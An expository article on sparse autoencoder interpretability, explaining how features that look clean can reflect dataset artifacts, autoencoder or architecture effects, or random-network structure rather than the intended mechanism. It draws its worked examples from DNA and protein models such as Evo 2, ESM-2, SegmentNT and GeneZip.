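# Interpretable features that encode dataset artifacts rather than the intended mechanism

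## What interpretable features are and how a clean one can mislead

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain, in terms people can follow, what a neural network computes. One of its main methods splits the network's internal activity into *features*, which are directions in that activity that are active on some inputs and inactive on others. Often all the inputs that activate a feature have something obvious in common, such as mentioning the same bridge or coming from the same family of proteins. Researchers call such a feature *monosemantic* because one description seems to cover it.

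A tidy description of a feature can still be wrong. Every dataset has *dataset artifacts*, which are regularities that come from how people collected, copied, filtered or labelled the data, and a network can learn these too. If the duplicated records in a dataset happen to be the ones that contain a certain gene, a feature that responds to duplication will look very much like a feature for the gene on that dataset. This mistake matters to biologists who search a model for discoveries, and to auditors who search one for hidden behaviour or flawed training data, because both treat the feature as evidence about something outside the network. Models of DNA, proteins and cells are useful for studying this problem because biologists can often check independently what a feature ought to mean.

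### How a sparse autoencoder works

A network turns each *token* of its input (a word fragment in text, usually a single letter in DNA) into a long list of numbers, called the activation vector. Interpreting each number, or *neuron*, separately mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a small language model in which one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper attributes this to *superposition*, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This works as long as few features are present at once.

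A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second, much smaller network that tries to undo this packing. The version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* has an encoder, a decoder and a training loss:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

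Here $x$ is the activation vector, a list of $d$ numbers, and $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. The vector $z$ holds the activations of $n$ features, with $n$ usually several times larger than $d$. The encoder $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is an $n \times d$ matrix of learned weights, the decoder $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a $d \times n$ matrix, and $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is a learned offset of $d$ numbers. The encoder gives every feature a score; TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Column $i$ of the decoder is the direction $d_i$ that belongs to feature $i$, so the reconstruction is just a weighted sum of the few directions still active:

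$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{pre}} + \sum_i z_i\,d_i$$

The loss $L$, the reconstruction error, is the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt vector.

An older design, with no fixed $k$, sets negative scores to zero and adds a penalty $\lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$ to the loss, where $\lVert z \rVert_1$ is the sum of the activations' sizes and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A newer one, BatchTopK, keeps the $kB$ largest scores across a batch of $B$ inputs, so more than $k$ features can be active on a complicated input and fewer on a simple one. *Interpreting Evo 2*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, uses BatchTopK to study Evo 2, a DNA model. That SAE has $d = 4{,}096$, $n = 32{,}768$ and $k = 64$, so about one feature in 500 is active at a typical position.

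Any direction that helps reconstruct common activations with few active features lowers the SAE's loss. The loss doesn't depend on the direction's meaning, its relation to biology, or even its effect on the network's output. If the network represents an artifact that appears often enough, the SAE can therefore learn a feature for it, just as it can for a real mechanism.

### Some genome vocabulary

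DNA is a chain of four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. The letters pair up across its two strands, so biologists measure its length in base pairs. An organism's whole DNA is its genome. A gene is a stretch of DNA that holds the instructions for a product, most often a protein (a chain of amino acids), and the coding sequence is the part that specifies the protein. In animals and plants, the coding parts of a gene usually lie in blocks called exons, separated by introns, which the cell cuts out.

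A *reference genome* is the sequence researchers use as the standard for a species. Software assembles it from many shorter fragments, and the result can contain errors or foreign DNA. Genomes also contain *repeats*. In a tandem repeat, the copies lie side by side, as in CACACACA. Scattered repeats are near-identical copies in distant places, most of them left by mobile stretches of DNA that copied themselves. A model can predict the second copy from the first without learning what either does, which is one reason some developers give repeats less weight in a DNA model's training loss.

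*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) introduced Evo 2, which was trained on 9 trillion base pairs and is the largest DNA model in the cases below.

### How features get their names

An SAE produces unnamed, numbered features. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, distinguish some terms that people often confuse. A feature is a number the network computes. A concept is a quality, described in ordinary language, that an input has or lacks. An interpretable feature is one whose values correlate with whether a single concept is present.

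The simplest way to assign a concept to a feature is to sort many inputs by how strongly they activate it and read the top of the list. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of features, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used a language model. They recorded activations over 10 million tokens of text, showed the model 40 short passages per feature with the active tokens marked, and asked for a description. A scoring model then used the description to try to tell activating passages from others. Descriptions based only on the strongest activations were specific but missed much of what else activated the feature, while sampling evenly across strengths could give descriptions too vague to be useful.

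A label can be broader than its feature. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the label "stop" earned a high score. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this systematically by having a language model write new passages resembling a feature's activating examples and counting how often the feature fired on them. Of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poorly written passages do not explain these failures, because human raters, who did not know which passages were which, found 79% of those that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for genuine activating text. The label therefore misses whatever separates the passages that activate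 such a feature from those that do not, which could be a finer concept or an artifact of the data.

Biology allows a stricter comparison, because databases already record where many structures lie. Count the positions where the feature fires and the annotated concept is present (true positives, TP), where it fires without the concept (false positives, FP), and where the concept is present but the feature is silent (false negatives, FN). Then

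$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of a feature's firings that occur on examples of the concept, recall is the share of the concept's examples on which the feature fires, and F1 is high only if both are high.

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, scored features from the protein model ESM-2 in this way against 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database. They changed recall to mean the share of *regions* in which a feature fired at least once. This raised recall from 0.011 to 1.0 for one feature, which had perfect precision but fired on only two fixed positions in a protein region hundreds of amino acids long. They accepted any match whose F1 exceeded 0.5 in both halves of their data, and found up to 2,548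 matching features in a layer, compared with at most 46 matching neurons. That threshold is fairly low, since a feature can pass with nearly half its firings outside the concept. However, some apparent errors were gaps in Swiss-Prot. For example, one feature fired on a protein without the expected label, and another database confirmed that the protein had the motif.

Researchers can also start from a concept and look for features that match it. The Evo 2 team did this with *contrastive search*. To find features for coding sequence, the method averages each feature's activation over coding positions and over non-coding positions, then takes the difference. Researchers then inspect and score the features with the largest differences. Subtraction cancels whatever the two groups share, such as a general feature for bacterial DNA, but keeps everything that differs between them, including any artifact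 that happens to accompany one group.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) warns that searching through so many candidates also produces matches by luck. If each of 32,768 unrelated features had a 1% chance of passing some threshold, about 330 would pass. Testing on held-out data removes most of these, but it doesn't help with an artifact that runs through the whole dataset, because the held-out half has the artifact too.

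### Four things a clean feature may reflect

Suppose a feature fires on coding sequence with a high F1. Researchers hope this means it tracks the *intended mechanism*, which here is whatever makes the stretch code for a protein. What counts as intended depends on the researcher. For example, a scattered repeat is a nuisance to someone who studies gene regulation, but it is what a researcher working on mobile DNA wants to study.

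The feature may instead track a *real but non-causal correlation*. Coding regions tend to be richer in G and C than their surroundings, so a feature for GC-rich DNA would pick out many of them. This correlation will often hold in a newly sequenced genome, but a GC-rich stretch may not code for anything.

An *artifact of the model's training data* is an association that comes from how the data were collected. For example, a few well-studied genes may appear in hundreds of near-identical records, and the feature may recognise those records. If the data are collected or filtered differently, the match weakens or disappears. This distinguishes an artifact from a natural correlation. The activations alone seldom show which of the two a feature reflects, so someone has to find out where the data came from.

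Finally, the feature may be a *product of the SAE, of the SAE's training data or of the model's architecture*. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For the language model Llama 3 8B, the two SAEs shared only 30% of their features. Features without a counterpart could still look clean. In a smaller model, one such feature, for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, had a description score of 0.865, but the most similar feature in the other SAE was largely unrelated. Such a feature may well be a real pattern that the other SAE missed, so failure to recur is only a warning that the feature might be an artifact.

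Correlated data can also distort what an SAE learns. In toy models, where the true features are known, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that when one feature tended to occur together with others, the SAE mixed a component of it into the features it learned for the others. Which features fire also depends on the text given to the SAE. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in a large SAE for Gemma 2 9B never fired on their web sample, but only 1% never fired on text closer to the SAE's training data.

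*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) gives the clearest case of features produced by the architecture. Many language models produce a few enormous activation values, which can put up to 99.9% of the variation along a single direction. A TopK SAE can reconstruct that direction from infinitely many combinations of features, so different training runs learn different ones. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 features that mattered most to the model's predictions had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 picked at random. Adding a penalty on activation size raised the share of top-50 features that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction. This suggests that the instability comes from the training objective rather than the text. The dominant direction also inflates the usual quality score. An SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B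 explained 99.96% of the total variation but left a third of the variation outside that direction unexplained.

Retraining the SAE is therefore a reasonable check for features that the SAE itself introduced, but a poor one for dataset artifacts. If the network has learned to recognise duplicated records, a new SAE trained on the same activations is as likely as the first to find a feature for them. A related problem is that SAEs find some interpretable features even in networks with random weights.

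### An example with 1,000 sequences

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 DNA sequences, 100 contain the mechanism of interest. An artifact, perhaps a fragment of laboratory DNA, is present in 90 of those 100 and in 10 of the other 900. A feature fires exactly where the artifact is.

| Sequence contains | Number | Feature fires |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism and artifact | 90 | yes |
| Mechanism only | 10 | no |
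| Artifact only | 10 | yes |
| Neither | 890 | no |

The feature fires on 100 sequences, 90 of which contain the mechanism, so its precision for the mechanism is 90/100 = 0.90. The mechanism appears in 100 sequences in total, so recall is also 0.90, and so is F1. These scores are excellent by the usual standards, even though the feature does not respond to the mechanism at all. A feature that did track the mechanism, but missed 10 cases and fired wrongly on 10 others, would have the same scores. Reading examples may not reveal the problem either, because if a labeller draws ten of the firing sequences at random, there is about one chance in three that all ten contain the mechanism.

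The evidence is in the 20 sequences where mechanism and artifact come apart. The feature is silent on all 10 that have only the mechanism and fires on all 10 that have only the artifact. When such cases are too rare to find, an experimenter can make them:

| Data | Feature fires on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 100 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Artifact removed from the 90 sequences with both | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
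| Artifact added to the 890 sequences with neither | 990 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| New collection, artifact in a random tenth of sequences | about 100 | about 0.10 | about 0.10 | about 0.10 |

The imperfect mechanism feature would keep its 0.90 under both edits, as long as they left the mechanism and its surroundings intact. That takes some care with DNA, because deleting letters shifts everything after them. The bigger difficulty is that someone has to suspect the artifact before they can remove it. The edits also show only that the feature follows the scrap of DNA. The first three rows would look the same if the scrap naturally occurred alongside the mechanism.

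### Two senses of "causal"

Researchers often go beyond correlation by intervening on a feature. In an *ablation*, they set it to zero and measure how the model's output changes. In *steering*, they increase it and observe which way the output moves. If the output responds, the feature is causal within the model, but it may not represent a cause in the world. Suppose the network in the example uses its artifact feature to predict upcoming letters. Ablating the feature will make those predictions worse on 100 sequences, 90 of which contain the mechanism, but this is not evidence that the network has learned anything about the mechanism.

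*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence by Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which runs from association through intervention to counterfactuals about a single case. In this framework, an SAE with automatic labels provides evidence of association, and an ablation supports a claim about how that change affects the model on the prompts tested. Recovering the variables that generated the data is harder still, and typically requires observations in which those variables change separately. If sentiment and topic always change together, no method can determine from that data which of the two a feature represents. The 1,000 sequences come close to this, because the mechanism and the artifact coincide in all but 20 of them.

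A feature can also match a concept but have no causal effect on the model. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested a published SAE for GPT-2 small on 83 concepts and found this for 14% of the features that matched a concept. The study is small and covers one layer, so the percentage is a rough estimate. Large effects can mislead too. When Delisle and Tan examined the most damaging ablations in four models, they could reproduce 88–100% of the average damage while leaving the giant direction intact. This fits their explanation that the features' other components normally cancel one another, and that deleting one feature upsets the balance. If so, the damage reflects how the SAE divided up the activations more than what the feature does in the original network.

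Collagen-like proteins have the amino acid glycine at every third position, and three ESM-2 features activate on that pattern. In Simon and Zou's steering experiment, increasing any of these features at one glycine raised the model's predicted probability of another glycine three positions along. This is solid evidence that the features help produce the three-position repeat in the model's predictions. It doesn't show that they encode the reason for the repeat, which is that no bulkier amino acid fits inside collagen's tightly wound triple helix. A model that had only learned to continue three-letter repeats could pass the same test.

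## Interpretable features in untrained and randomized models

Simon and Zou's steering experiment shows that the collagen features affect ESM-2's predictions, but it doesn't show how much a model has to learn before interpretable features appear. Researchers test this with an *untrained control*, in which they repeat the analysis with random weights and see how many interpretable features still appear. Some randomize the network under study, so that it contains no learned knowledge. Others keep the trained network and randomize part of the SAE, which still receives activations that contain learned structure. Both kinds of control have scored surprisingly well.

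### Features from networks with random weights

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The study compared each trained model with three random versions. One was the model before any training. The other two replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and one of these also randomized the embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens. As a lower baseline, the study fed the trained model noise, giving each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

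The team scored 100 features from each SAE with fuzzing, a version of the automatic labelling test described earlier. Llama 3.1 70B, a language model, describes a feature, then uses that description to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage activate the feature. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a correctly marked passage ranks above a wrongly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

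In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise version stayed near chance. Sixteen randomly sampled features from the trained model scored between 0.63 and 0.99, and five from the early layers of the noise version scored between 0.46 and 0.57. The SAEs also reconstructed random and trained activations about equally well. Neither changing the dictionary size nor training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text made much difference. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores separate trained from random single-layer networks.

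One feature from a fully randomized model fired on "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the name of a lighting company, Stark Raving Solutions. The labelling model described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Another random feature fired on "tasks" in passages about both cryptocurrency and mitochondria, and a third fired on the letters "lat" in latimes, superlativeness and Dovlatov. Each feature is clean in the sense that it responds to one thing, but that thing is a token, and a network can tell tokens apart without training.

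### Why structure in the input survives random layers

Random layers scramble their input, but they scramble it the same way every time. The token "tasks" always enters the network as the same vector and passes through the same fixed weights, so something recognisable comes out. Heap and colleagues set this out with a simple model. Suppose an input vector is a sparse mixture of features:

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon$$

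Here $z$ is a list of mostly zeros that records which features are present, the columns of $D$ are their directions, and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. A layer that multiplies $x$ by a random matrix $W$ produces

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The layer changes each feature's direction from a column of $D$ to the corresponding column of $WD$, but it leaves the list $z$ unchanged, so the same few features are present on the same inputs. As long as $W$ keeps the directions reasonably distinct, an SAE can find the features after the layer about as well as before it.

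This equation leaves out the nonlinear steps in real networks, so the team also passed artificial sparse data through a small random network and found that the output was still sparse. The network also seemed to add sparsity. Both GloVe word vectors, a standard set of numerical representations of words, and plain noise became easier to rebuild from a few features after passing through it.

The apparent features could therefore come from the text, the random layers or both, and the study does not establish which matters more in Pythia. The noise version suggests that the text matters a great deal. It kept all the trained layers, yet its features became uninterpretable when words no longer had consistent vectors.

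### Randomizing the autoencoder instead

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model but restricted what the SAE could learn. The *frozen decoder* variant has fixed, random feature directions, so training changes only the encoder, which determines when each feature fires. The *soft-frozen decoder* lets each direction move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at or above 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). The *frozen encoder* keeps its random weights, so training can adjust only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

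They compared these baselines with ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. In *sparse probing*, the experimenter picks the single feature whose activation differs most between texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment, and uses it to classify new texts. Guessing scores 0.50. In *causal editing*, the experimenter copies feature values from one word to another. For example, to change which country Paris is in, the experimenter replaces values at "Paris" with those from "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and at leaving other facts alone.

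The table gives averages over three runs for one design, BatchTopK, in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, with about 160 features active at a time.

| SAE | What training can change | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Everything | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | When features fire | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | When features fire; directions within a limit | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
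| Frozen encoder | Firing thresholds and directions | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The headline comparison uses the best baseline on each test, which scored 0.87 against the trained SAE's 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. No single baseline reached all three scores. Although the differences are small, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons across both models.

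The results also depend on how random each baseline is. The interpretability score depends on when a feature fires, which the soft-frozen SAE learns freely. Only the frozen encoder makes the firing rule random, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. The soft limit on directions is also loose. A vector at cosine similarity 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ along a new direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. But this looseness can't fully explain the results, because tightening the limit to 0.95 lowered probing only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68.

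The probing result has a simpler explanation, which Korznikov and colleagues also give, that many features in a dictionary of 73,728 will match by chance. In the editing test, an edit that did nothing would score 0.5, because it would leave both the target and everything else unchanged. Even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 in Llama and in a later layer of Gemma, so the test could hardly distinguish a good SAE from a bad one in those layers.

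### A test where the true features are known

Nobody knows the true features of Gemma, so the same team also built artificial data. They drew 3,200 random directions $f_i$ in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation vector by adding up about 20 of them. The SAE had the right number of features and the right sparsity. The team measured reconstruction and recovery separately:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x]\rVert^2}, \qquad \text{recovery}(f_i) = \max_j \cos(f_i, d_j)$$

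The first is the share of the variation in the data that the SAE reproduces. The second is the similarity between the true feature $f_i$ and the closest learned direction $d_j$.

In the more realistic version, some features appeared in about one sample in 16 and others in one in 300,000. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9% of the true features, while TopK recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK found 99.9%, but BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 at a cosine similarity above 0.8, despite explaining about 67% of the variance. An SAE with thousands of directions in a 100-dimensional space can combine them in many ways to approximate a vector, and most of those combinations use the wrong directions.

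TopK's advantage did not carry over to real language models, where its frozen versions also came close to the trained one. The artificial features were also independent of one another, which is rarely true of language or DNA. But TopK again did best on a separate benchmark with correlated features.

Almost all the features the SAEs recovered were common. If this holds for DNA models, an SAE will be much more likely to find a feature for an abundant repeat than one for a rare regulatory element. Goodfire's SAE for Evo 2 uses BatchTopK, one of the three designs with poor recovery, although we can't determine from artificial data how many of Evo 2's features it missed.

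### A much wider gap in a protein model

Lu, Bau and Jin (2026), in *RumiFold*, obtained a very different result. RumiFold is a version of the language model Qwen3-8B that they trained to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape and answer questions about its function. Their TopK SAEs, with 16,384 features each, take as input the internal values that RumiFold uses when it answers. Using 100,000 proteins, they compared the features with 9,276 concepts annotated in Swiss-Prot. Some concepts describe single amino acids, such as whether one binds a metal, and others describe whole proteins, such as which family a protein belongs to.

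A feature received a label only if it predicted a concept on held-out proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size did. In the SAE for the version of RumiFold trained on protein functions, 13.7% of features passed, compared with 1.1% for the untrained dictionary. One feature identified histidines that bind ubiquinone, a molecule involved in energy production, with an F1 of 0.96. Another identified cysteines joined in disulfide bonds, with an F1 of 0.75.

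Part of this twelvefold difference comes from the rule itself, which bases its threshold on the untrained dictionary, so few of that dictionary's features can exceed it. Comparing the shares of features above a threshold also tends to make a difference look more dramatic than comparing averages does.

The main reason, though, is probably the kind of concept involved. In the text studies, a language model can write whatever description fits a feature, and almost any common word has a meaning it can describe. Proteins have only 20 or so kinds of token, the amino acids, and recognising one gives little information about a protein's family or active site. Simon and Zou provide the most useful comparison because they trained SAEs on protein models with random weights, much as Heap and colleagues did with text. Those SAEs had features for individual amino acids but for none of the complex biological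 concepts tested. The gap was therefore wide even though the SAEs had learned normally, which suggests that an untrained dictionary does not cause it.

Using a fixed list of concepts is not enough to separate learned from unlearned features either. Sparse probing also uses concepts chosen in advance, yet the baselines came within a few points of the trained SAE. Single words reveal a lot about sentiment or programming language, so a crude feature can score well. An annotation test seems to separate learned from unlearned features when the concept depends on how tokens combine. Running both kinds of scoring on the same set of features would settle the point, but nobody has done so yet.

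A higher share of labelled features doesn't necessarily mean better features. In ESM-C, the protein model that supplies RumiFold's input, 21.3% of features had labels, and most of those detected protein families. RumiFold's internal values yielded fewer labelled features, but these covered 19 of 69 active-site concepts, compared with 7 for ESM-C.

Most of RumiFold's labelled features also detect families or domains, and related proteins resemble each other because they share an ancestor. A feature could therefore pass a test on held-out relatives by detecting inherited sequence unrelated to the protein's function. Lu and colleagues did not remove or add any feature to test how the model's output changed. Their control shows that the SAE found structure that an untrained dictionary does not pick up, but a dataset artifact that the model learned in training would also pass this control. Decode-gLM,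 a DNA study discussed below, also included an untrained control, and one of its features led to the discovery of contaminated reference genomes.

### More abstract features in trained models

The main reply to the random-network result is that trained models have more abstract features, and that average interpretability scores don't measure this. Heap and colleagues make this argument themselves and support it with a measure of how widely a feature's activation spreads across different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples, the spread is the entropy

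$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A feature that fires only on "tasks" has an entropy of zero. Average entropy rose with depth in trained models but stayed low in random ones. For example, among the 16 features sampled from the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model, the two from the first layer sampled had entropies of 0.01 and 0.05 on the study's scale, while all eight from the deeper half were above 0.4.

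Only the trained model had features that combined high entropy with a high interpretability score. This combination is better evidence than high entropy alone, which proves little because features in the noise version also had it, firing on many tokens with no pattern. One feature in the trained model that had both fired on parts of the names of Lena Dunham, Angelina Jolie and Helena Bonham Carter, with an entropy of 0.64 and an interpretability score of 0.90.

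The usual score can even penalize abstract features. In the same small sample, the average score fell from 0.92 in the shallower half of the model to 0.79 in the deeper half. All five examples for one deep feature concern the company Procter & Gamble, which a human reader would spot at once. The labelling model described the feature as short fragments of words, and the feature scored 0.71, compared with 0.99 for a feature for the word "black".

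Korznikov and colleagues' results are consistent with this reply. Some of their frozen SAEs had features for future deadlines and for words that express kindness, but those SAEs were applied to Gemma, a trained model. Gemma had already learned to represent such ideas, and a partly random SAE could pick some of them up. Abstract features from a network with random weights would count against the reply, but Heap and colleagues found none.

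An abstract feature is evidence that the model learned from its data, but not that it learned the intended mechanism. For example, a licence notice copied into thousands of web pages contains many different words, so a feature that detects it would have high entropy and be easy to describe. The feature would still reflect how the dataset was collected.

### Whether a feature fires on new examples

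Another check is *feature sensitivity*, which Tian and colleagues used to find the clean but unreliable features in their study. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate it and asked for 10 similar ones. They left out any written description of the feature because a vague one would produce vague passages and make the feature look less sensitive than it is. A feature that fires on seven of the 10 new passages has a sensitivity of 0.7.

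Most of the tested features had high sensitivity. Sensitivity was only weakly correlated with the interpretability score (0.24), so it adds information. One known cause of low sensitivity is *absorption*, in which a general mathematics feature fails to activate on algebra because a more specific algebra feature activates instead. The SAE then needs one fewer active feature, but the general feature misses cases it should cover. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, across seven SAE designs. The method skips features that are rare or need long context, which removed 79% of the features sampled from a million-feature SAE, so these results describe simpler features.

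The measure should detect some artifacts better than others. A feature that activates on particular memorized passages will probably not activate on newly written ones, so its sensitivity will be low. The "tasks" feature from a random network would probably score very well, because any new passage about tasks is likely to contain the word. The measure would also miss an artifact that the writing model copies along with the topic, such as a standard page layout.

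### Predictions that depend on position

Some regularities come from the model's design. SegmentNT, a fine-tuned version of the DNA model Nucleotide Transformer, gives each letter of DNA probabilities for 14 kinds of element, including exons and introns. Its outputs are supervised predictions, not SAE features, but they show how a network can add a pattern that the DNA lacks.

Ebbert, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic contextual biases in SegmentNT potentially relevant to other nucleotide transformer models*, placed a single letter from an exon of the gene APOE at every possible position in an input window of 24,576 letters by sliding the window along the genome. SegmentNT's predictions for the letter should be almost constant near the middle of the window, where it has thousands of neighbours on both sides, but they rose and fell in a cycle of 24 letters. The intron probability ranged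 from 7.9% to 31.0%, and a shift of only three positions could move it between those values. The exon probability ranged from 93.8% to 97.8%. SegmentNT calculates the two probabilities separately, so they need not add up to 100%. The team found similar cycles for all 30 letters they tested, across ten genes.

For this letter, the cycle would not change a yes-or-no call at a threshold of 50%. Being near the edges of the window has a larger effect. Across APOE, SegmentNT identified exons with 98.3% accuracy when each letter was in the middle of the window. When each letter came last, the exon probabilities were low even inside exons. Ebbert and colleagues attribute this edge effect mostly to missing context on one side. After they rescaled the scores separately for each position, accuracy was 98.5% in the middle, 91.2% at the start and 93.1% at the end, so the scores at the edges still contained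 most of the information.

The 24-letter cycle is harder to explain by missing context. SegmentNT reads DNA in six-letter tokens, and part of its architecture needs at least four tokens, or 24 letters, at a time. Its position encoding is also periodic. The team suspects these design choices but did not retrain the model to find out which is responsible. Averaging predictions over many shifted windows would smooth out the cycle but would require running the model many times.

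A feature that follows the model's 24-letter cycle could easily be mistaken for one that tracks the *reading frame*, the division of coding DNA into the groups of three letters that cells read. Because 24 is a multiple of three, the cycle stays in step with those groups within one exon. Sliding the input window by one letter would distinguish the two, because the reading frame moves with the DNA while the model's cycle stays fixed to the window.

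## How DNA models are trained on repetitive genomes

SegmentNT's 24-letter cycle comes from the model's design, but DNA itself also contains strong regularities. The most abundant are repeats, which fill about half of the human genome. In maize, about 85% of the genome consists of *transposable elements*, the mobile DNA behind most scattered repeats. *From few to many*, a review of genomics beyond the usual laboratory species, compares a carnivorous bladderwort, which has 82 million base pairs, with the flowering plant *Paris japonica*, which has 150 billion, about 1,800 times as many. The review attributes such differences in genome size among plants to the balance between the DNA that transposable elements add and the DNA that deletions remove.

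Alu, the most common repeat family in humans, has more than a million copies of about 300 letters each, which make up roughly a tenth of all human DNA. A model that recognises Alu has learned something true about the human genome, so a feature for Alu isn't automatically an artifact. It becomes one if a researcher mistakes it for something else, or if it matches the way people have marked and filtered repeats more closely than the DNA itself.

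### How repeats are annotated

Most annotators find repeats with RepeatMasker, which compares a genome with a library of known repeat families. If a species has no good library, they have to build one first. *The poplar pathogen Sphaerulina musiva has a dynamic genome architecture*, a study of a fungus, follows the usual steps. The researchers built a library for each genome with RepeatModeler, marked the copies with RepeatMasker, and then ran gene-finding software on the marked genomes. A separate program, Tandem Repeats Finder, looks for tandem repeats.

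RepeatMasker can mark repeats by writing them in lower case and the rest of the sequence in upper case. This *soft-masking* keeps every letter, whereas hard-masking replaces the letters in repeats with N.

The difference between "acgt" and "ACGT" has no biological meaning. Lower case marks sequence that a program classified as a repeat, which depends on the repeat library and on how closely a copy must match it. Old copies of a transposable element collect mutations until the program no longer detects them, so the same ancient repeat may be in lower case in one release of a genome and in upper case in the next.

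### Why repeats are easy to learn

Next-letter training adds up a model's errors over every position, so a pattern matters in proportion to the number of letters it helps to predict. Rough knowledge of the Alu repeat helps to predict about 300 million letters of human DNA, about 200,000 times as many as knowledge of one unique gene with 1,500 coding letters.

Repeats are also easier to predict letter by letter. The usual measure is *perplexity*:

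$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

Here $p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct letter $x_t$ given the letters before it. Perplexity is 4 if the model always assigns the four letters equal probability, and 1 if it always predicts the correct letter with certainty.

In *GeneZip*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured perplexity separately for repeats and for other DNA in the same windows. The model, also called GeneZip, has 70 million parameters and shortens long stretches of DNA before processing them. They trained it on the human genome, leaving out chromosomes 8, 9 and 10, and tested it on those chromosomes and on mouse DNA. The first four rows of the table are classes of transposable element. Alu is a SINE, or short interspersed element.

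| Repeat | Human: repeat | Human: other DNA | Mouse: repeat | Mouse: other DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINE | 1.69 | 2.94 | 3.37 | 3.59 |
| LINE (long interspersed element) | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.35 | 3.60 |
| LTR element | 2.28 | 2.87 | 3.61 | 3.58 |
| DNA transposon | 2.67 | 2.85 | 2.97 | 3.58 |
| Tandem repeat | 1.97 | 2.87 | 1.97 | 3.65 |

Random guessing gives a loss of 2 bits per DNA letter. GeneZip lowers this by about 1.2 bits in a human SINE and 0.4 bits in the surrounding DNA. A second model that shortens DNA differently had almost the same perplexities, so the pattern probably doesn't depend on GeneZip's design.

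GeneZip predicts human SINEs very well but mouse SINEs only slightly better than other mouse DNA. Mice have largely different SINE families, so the model seems to have learned the particular human families. It predicts tandem repeats as well in mouse DNA as in human DNA, because it can do so by copying letters it has just read.

Holding out chromosomes gives little protection here because the training chromosomes contain hundreds of thousands of copies of the same SINEs. A feature that encodes a family's typical sequence would easily pass a test on a held-out chromosome.

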